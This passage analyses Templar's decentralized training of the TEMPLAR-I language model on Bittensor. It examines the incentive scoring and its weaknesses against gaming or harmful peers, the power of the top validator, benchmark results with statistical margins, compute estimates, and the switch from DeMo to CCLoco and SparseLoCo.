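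Squaring the scores was meant to stop people from splitting their hardware among many registrations. Lidin and colleagues give the example of someone with ten GPUs, who should use them all to produce one excellent update instead of ten ordinary ones. Under the formula, combining two peers into one earns more only if the combined peer scores more than 1.41 times (the square root of 2) what each would score alone. For ten GPUs, the figure is 3.16. Lidin and colleagues don't report how scores rose with computing, so it is unclear whether squaring was enough. Squaring also doesn't stop someone from submitting one good update under two registrations, since both would get the full score.

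As a side effect, subtracting the lowest score meant that a copier could earn a little as long as another peer did worse. If three peers score 10, 0 and −2, the subtraction turns these into 12, 2 and 0, and the peer that originally scored 0 gets almost 3% of the pay.

The best peers earned substantial rewards, up to 28 TAO (Bittensor's token) per day according to Learn Bittensor, but they had to keep improving to earn them. During the later 72-billion-parameter run, Templar Research shortened the processing time when it noticed that peers had become faster. This made the system more efficient, but it also meant that peers could need their earlier improvements just to meet the new minimum.

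### How long could a bad peer last?

The main weakness was the small number of loss tests. During the TEMPLAR-I run, validators tested five peers per round, and up to 250 could register, according to Templar's model card. With random selection, each of 250 peers would wait an average of 50 rounds, or 70 minutes, between tests, and about one in twenty would wait more than 150 rounds, or three and a half hours.

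Between loss tests, a peer that had earned a place in the top fifteen could start sending harmful updates. If they were on time and in the right format, they would pass the basic checks, and each would go into the combined update until a loss test selected that peer. Even then, one bad result might not be enough to remove it, because the ratings build up over many rounds. Lidin and colleagues write that Gauntlet could quickly reduce the influence of faulty peers. This is convincing for peers that went offline or lost synchronization, but less so for a peer that deliberately looked normal.

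Over a whole run of 20,000 rounds, each of 250 peers would get about 400 tests, enough to distinguish consistently good work from consistently bad work. But a sudden change in a peer's behavior was still a danger.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior might still never affect the scores, and that a single harmful update could still get through before Gauntlet downgraded its sender. Scaling the updates made the second risk much less serious, since one update among fifteen could no longer decide the result by its size alone.

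The loss test also rewarded only immediate improvement, so a peer could tune its settings to produce the largest possible immediate drop in loss, even if a different update would have been better for the model later. Lidin and colleagues mention such tuning as one way participants may have improved their updates. They treat it as a success of the incentives, but it could equally be a way of gaming them.

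Learn Bittensor says that AI training has "only about 5-7.5% tolerance for mistakes," compared with 49% dishonest participants for Bitcoin and 33% for other blockchains. It gives no experiment or source for the figure and does not explain whether it refers to peers, updates or something else. The range may come from one peer in fifteen, which is 6.7%, but that is a guess. No single percentage could be right for every kind of attack. Without scaling, one peer could ruin the combined update however many honest peers there were. With scaling, if the honest peers all agreed, as in the example above, it would take eight attackers out of fifteen to reverse the update's direction. Real updates are noisier, so fewer attackers could probably do damage.

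### The power of the top validator

These defenses depended on the validators being honest. Bittensor limits a dishonest validator's influence over pay by combining several validators' scores. The training had less protection, because the validator with the most stake published the list of the top fifteen peers and so effectively chose whose updates went into the model.

If the top validator published a bad list, an honest peer could have noticed, since all the updates were public and anyone could run the loss test. But a peer that ignored the list would have fallen out of sync and lost pay, so the synchronization rule gave peers a reason to follow the top validator even when it was wrong.

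A validator got this position by holding or attracting the most tokens. Having more tokens does not make a validator better at judging updates. *Bittensor Protocol* found that stake strongly predicted earnings across all of Bittensor's subnets while performance had only a weak effect, which gives some reason to doubt that the network's rewards favored good judgment. The analysis does not single out Templar, but Templar used the same stake system to choose the validator that its peers had to follow.

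## TEMPLAR-I in May 2025: results, comparisons and the replacement of DeMo

By the spring of 2025, Templar could compress and score updates, and it finally completed a full run. In May, the team reported that its peers had trained TEMPLAR-I, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, over 20,000 rounds. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for educational value. According to Templar's model card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, up to 250 peers could register and the top fifteen contributed to each round. Learn Bittensor reports that the run used about 200 GPUs, while TAO Times reports more than 200.

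The team published the finished model's weights on Hugging Face, and TAO Times reported that the model was also available on Chutes, a Bittensor service that runs models for users. TEMPLAR-I is a base model, so it continues text but has not been trained as a chatbot. Earlier checkpoints must have existed, because peers who joined late needed them, but the model card offers only the final version. The team published intermediate checkpoints for its later 72-billion-parameter model.

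### How long the run took

At 84 seconds each, 20,000 rounds take 19.4 days without interruption. Lidin and colleagues give no dates for the run. In late March, the newsletter TAO Times reported that training was stable at this size and did not mention a finished model. Templar's Hugging Face repository shows an upload from about May, and the technical report came out before the end of that month. The final run therefore probably took place between late March and mid-May, although it could already have been under way when the newsletter appeared.

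Jacob Steeves, who wrote Templar's first version, later gave a much longer time. "It took them 3 months to train a convincing 1B," he wrote in April 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026). Three months could be right if it includes failed attempts, restarts and pauses, since the team had already done more than 200 runs by late March. But Steeves had a reason to choose the longer figure, because he was promoting a replacement for Templar that he said would do the same job in a week.

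### How much text and computing it used

Nobody knows exactly how much text TEMPLAR-I's peers processed. If the fifteen selected peers had each processed the standard script's 400,000 tokens in every round, the total would be

$$15 \times 400{,}000 \times 20{,}000 = 120\ \text{billion tokens}$$

Peers sent only their pseudo-gradients, which don't show how much text went into them, so Lidin and colleagues estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. It could be near the lower end if some updates failed to arrive. For its later 72-billion-parameter run, Templar Research reduced its token estimate to account for failed uploads.

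The true figure is more likely above 120 billion than below it, because peers who ran the standard script unchanged could not keep their places. Peers also had time to process more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the standard 400,000 tokens require about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ per second at peak. At 40% of that speed, which Sarfi and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, those tokens would take about 7 seconds of an 84-second round. A peer that spent half of each round computing could have processed almost six times as many, so even 200 billion is not a firm upper limit.

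At 100 to 200 billion tokens, the computing that went into the model comes to

$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (1\ \text{to}\ 2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 0.7\ \text{to}\ 1.4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

This is small even for decentralized training. Epoch AI estimates 6 × 10²² operations for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which is 40 to 80 times as much. Templar's achievement was to finish a run with unvetted participants. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI* later called Templar's announcement a "watershed moment in decentralized AI," a description that is hard to defend on the basis of scale.

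The run also used far more GPU time than a model of this size needs. At 40% of peak speed, a single H100 could process 120 billion tokens in about 25 days. If 200 GPUs ran for all 19 days, they supplied about 3,900 GPU-days, more than 150 times as much. Some of them were probably slower than an H100 or ran for only part of the time, but even a tenth of that total would be far more than 25 GPU-days.

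Much of the extra capacity went unused by design. Only the top fifteen peers' updates counted in each round, so if every peer had one GPU, about one GPU in thirteen contributed to the model. The other peers competed for those places and served as replacements. The top fifteen also spent part of each round compressing, uploading, downloading and waiting. The team did not publish a cost comparison with centralized training.

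### The benchmark scores

Lidin and colleagues compared TEMPLAR-I with two models of about the same size. One was an AdamW baseline that they trained centrally on FineWeb-Edu for the same number of steps as TEMPLAR-I. Each step used as many tokens as fifteen peers processing 400,000 each. They took the scores for the other model, called DeMo 1B here, from the original DeMo paper.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
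|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPLAR-I | FineWeb-Edu | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| AdamW baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |
| DeMo 1B | Dolma | 100 billion | 48.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

They describe TEMPLAR-I's results as competitive, and on these three tests it was indeed about level with the AdamW baseline. To see how much the small differences mean, treat the questions in each benchmark as a random sample of all the questions that someone might have asked. A model that gets a fraction p of n questions right has a standard error of

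$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the difference between two such scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The following table uses the sizes of the standard test sets and gives the 95% margin for a difference.

| Benchmark | Questions | TEMPLAR-I minus AdamW | TEMPLAR-I minus DeMo 1B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.0 | +3.0 | ±1.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | −0.5 | +1.4 | ±2.9 |
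| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | +0.3 | +4.2 | ±2.8 |

The differences from AdamW, about nine questions on PIQA and seven on ARC-Easy, are well within the margins. Because the two models answered the same questions, the true margins are probably somewhat narrower than those in the table. But a nine-question difference would be significant only if the models had disagreed on about twenty or fewer of PIQA's 1,838 questions, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. The scores therefore can't show which model is better, and the real difference could be a point or two in either direction.

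TEMPLAR-I's leads over DeMo 1B on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are too large to be sampling error, but the training text probably explains them. The AdamW baseline, which used neither DeMo nor Templar's peers, beat DeMo 1B by almost the same amounts (3.0, 1.9 and 3.9 points). Its AdamW settings came from the DeMo paper, whose own AdamW model was trained on Dolma and scored 43% on HellaSwag and 51% on ARC-Easy. The baseline, trained on FineWeb-Edu with a fifth more tokens and a larger batch, scored about eight points higher on both. Text chosen for its educational value would plausibly help with school science questions.

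The baseline's inherited settings were also a weakness. DeMo's developers later found that a carefully tuned AdamW beat DeMo, so a better-tuned baseline might have beaten TEMPLAR-I too.

### Equal scores from unequal work

Both models trained for 20,000 steps and reached about the same scores, so TEMPLAR-I did about as well as the baseline per step. The comparison per token is uncertain because nobody measured how many tokens the peers processed. TEMPLAR-I needed two-thirds more text than the baseline if they processed 200 billion tokens, but a sixth less if they processed 100 billion. It almost certainly did far worse per GPU-hour.

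In the controlled tests by Sarfi and colleagues, DeMo did worse than AdamW on the same amount of text, so on its own it would probably have fallen behind here too. Extra text from the peers, the baseline's untuned settings, or the length of the run could have closed that gap for TEMPLAR-I. It trained on roughly 80 to 170 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in those tests, and a slower method may have time to catch up in a longer run.

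The team could have helped to separate these explanations by training a model centrally with DeMo on FineWeb-Edu, using fifteen workers that each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per step. Any difference between that model and TEMPLAR-I would have come from what the peers did. Without this comparison, and with only one completed run, it is hard to tell how much the incentives contributed to the model's quality.

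### The faster start

TEMPLAR-I's loss fell faster than the AdamW baseline's during the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues write that DeMo normally converges at roughly the same rate as Adam, so they attribute the lead to the peers. They suggest that the rewards encouraged peers to process more text or improve their pseudo-gradients in other ways, such as adjusting their settings for a larger immediate drop in loss.

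The first explanation is plausible, since peers had the time and the motive to process more text. But it doesn't explain why the lead appeared only in the first half. Extra text makes an update less noisy, and noise usually matters more late in training, when the remaining improvements are small. If extra text had been the main cause, the lead should have lasted or grown.

Settings chosen for an immediate drop in loss fit the pattern better, because they could speed up the early rounds without improving the final model. An AdamW baseline with poorly chosen settings could also have started slowly and caught up later. The published curves are consistent with both explanations.

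Templar's model card says that convergence "outpaced" the AdamW baseline per iteration, without the qualification about the first half. Learn Bittensor's summary is more accurate because it limits the advantage to the early phases of training.

Steeves later became much more critical of the incentives. In April 2026, TAO Daily quoted him as saying that Templar had forced everyone onto the same hardware and left miners "very limited in where they could optimize." The rules for TEMPLAR-I did not prescribe any hardware, but everyone had to train the same model on the same text collection with the same deadline, so miners competed mostly on speed.

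### Why Templar replaced DeMo

DeMo made each message much smaller, but peers still had to exchange messages after every batch, and Templar found that these exchanges often took as long as the computing. A peer could process a larger batch before each exchange, but the benefit diminishes as the batch grows, because a larger batch makes the direction of the next training step more accurate without adding more steps.

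DiLoCo makes better use of the extra text because each worker takes many steps between exchanges, but its messages are as large as the model. Templar replaced DeMo with CCLoco (Chunk Compressed DiLoCo), which combined DiLoCo's many local steps with DeMo's practice of sending only the largest values and saving the rest.

At the start of a CCLoco round, every peer has the same parameters, θ. Each peer then takes H ordinary AdamW steps on its own text, ending with slightly different parameters, θ′. Its pseudo-gradient is the total change over those steps, which it adds to the values left over from earlier rounds:

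$$\Delta = \theta - \theta', \qquad e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta$$

The peer divides e into the same 64 × 64 blocks as DeMo but skips the DCT. It sends the largest values in each block and subtracts them from its store:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \mathrm{top}_k(e), \qquad e \leftarrow e - \hat{\Delta}$$

Finally, everyone averages the messages and updates the shared model by that average. DeMo's sign step is no longer needed, because AdamW has already scaled each parameter's changes during the local steps.

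### The CCLoco tests

Templar tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens and eight workers. Between exchanges, each worker took 15 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 7.9 million tokens in total. The whole test took about 160 exchanges, instead of the 2,400 that DeMo would need. The workers sent 0.8% of their values each time. Templar reported a slightly lower loss than with either DeMo or DiLoCo, and messages almost 50 times smaller than those of a DiLoCo version that used 8 bits per value.

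The 50-fold figure is consistent with storing each value in 8 bits and its position in 12, which gives a 51-fold reduction. Templar's post on CCLoco also suggests storing positions in 8 bits, but 8 bits are too few for blocks of this size.

The first attempts to combine the two methods went badly. DiLoCo normally applies momentum to the averaged updates, and the team suspected that this reinforced old errors that the workers were trying to correct. Turning off that momentum gave much better results. Sarfi and colleagues later examined why. Removing the momentum from plain DiLoCo raised the loss of a 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87, but the benefit returned when each worker kept its own momentum, even if it repeatedly removed the largest values. This suggests that the store of unsent values can substitute for DiLoCo's momentum.

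The most surprising results concerned the DCT, the part of DeMo that had seemed most distinctive. Templar found that the transform helped a great deal when workers chose the largest values from a whole weight matrix at once. When they chose from small blocks instead, it helped much less, and with local steps it could make the model worse. Sarfi and colleagues published figures for the 512-million-parameter model, where a lower loss is better:

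| Method | Loss without DCT | Loss with DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange every batch, whole matrix | 3.48 | 2.84 |
| Exchange every batch, blocks (DeMo) | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Local steps, whole matrix | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Local steps, blocks | 2.72 | 2.75 |

The first row shows a serious failure that either the DCT or the blocks could fix. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that both work by limiting the influence of unusually large values. If a few rows of a matrix contain such values, those rows can take up most of the message, and the rest of the matrix gets almost no updates. Blocks guarantee every region a share of the message, and the DCT mixes the large values with their neighbors. With the blocks in place, the DCT lowered DeMo's loss by only 0.04.

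With local steps, the DCT raised the loss by 0.03 and the blocks lowered it by only 0.01. These figures support dropping the DCT better than they support the claim in Templar's earlier post that blocks significantly improved CCLoco. Differences this small, with one figure per setting, are weak evidence on their own. But dropping the DCT also saved computation, so it was worth removing even if it did no harm. Blocks still had practical advantages, such as shorter positions.

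The local steps mattered more than either. Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo, a further development of CCLoco that sends each value in about 2 bits. Sending 3% of values, it reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.83 for DeMo and 2.69 for AdamW. Each worker sent about 2.8 gigabytes in total, roughly a ninth as much as a DeMo worker. In a live test with an 8-billion-parameter model, peers spent about 4.5 minutes computing and 12 seconds communicating each round.

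Taking more local steps raises the loss because the workers' models drift further apart before each exchange. At the same 3%, SparseLoCo's loss rose to 2.83 with 50 local steps and 2.96 with 100. Peers could limit the increase by sending more values, but this used up some of the bandwidth they had saved.

### What followed on Subnet 3

The team used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, which it announced in March 2026. Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 peers contributed and that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026. In *Breaking of the Covenant*, macrozack recounts that the team, which had been running three subnets on Bittensor, left in April. Steeves restarted Subnet 3 as Teutonic,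 a contest in which the best single model takes all the rewards.
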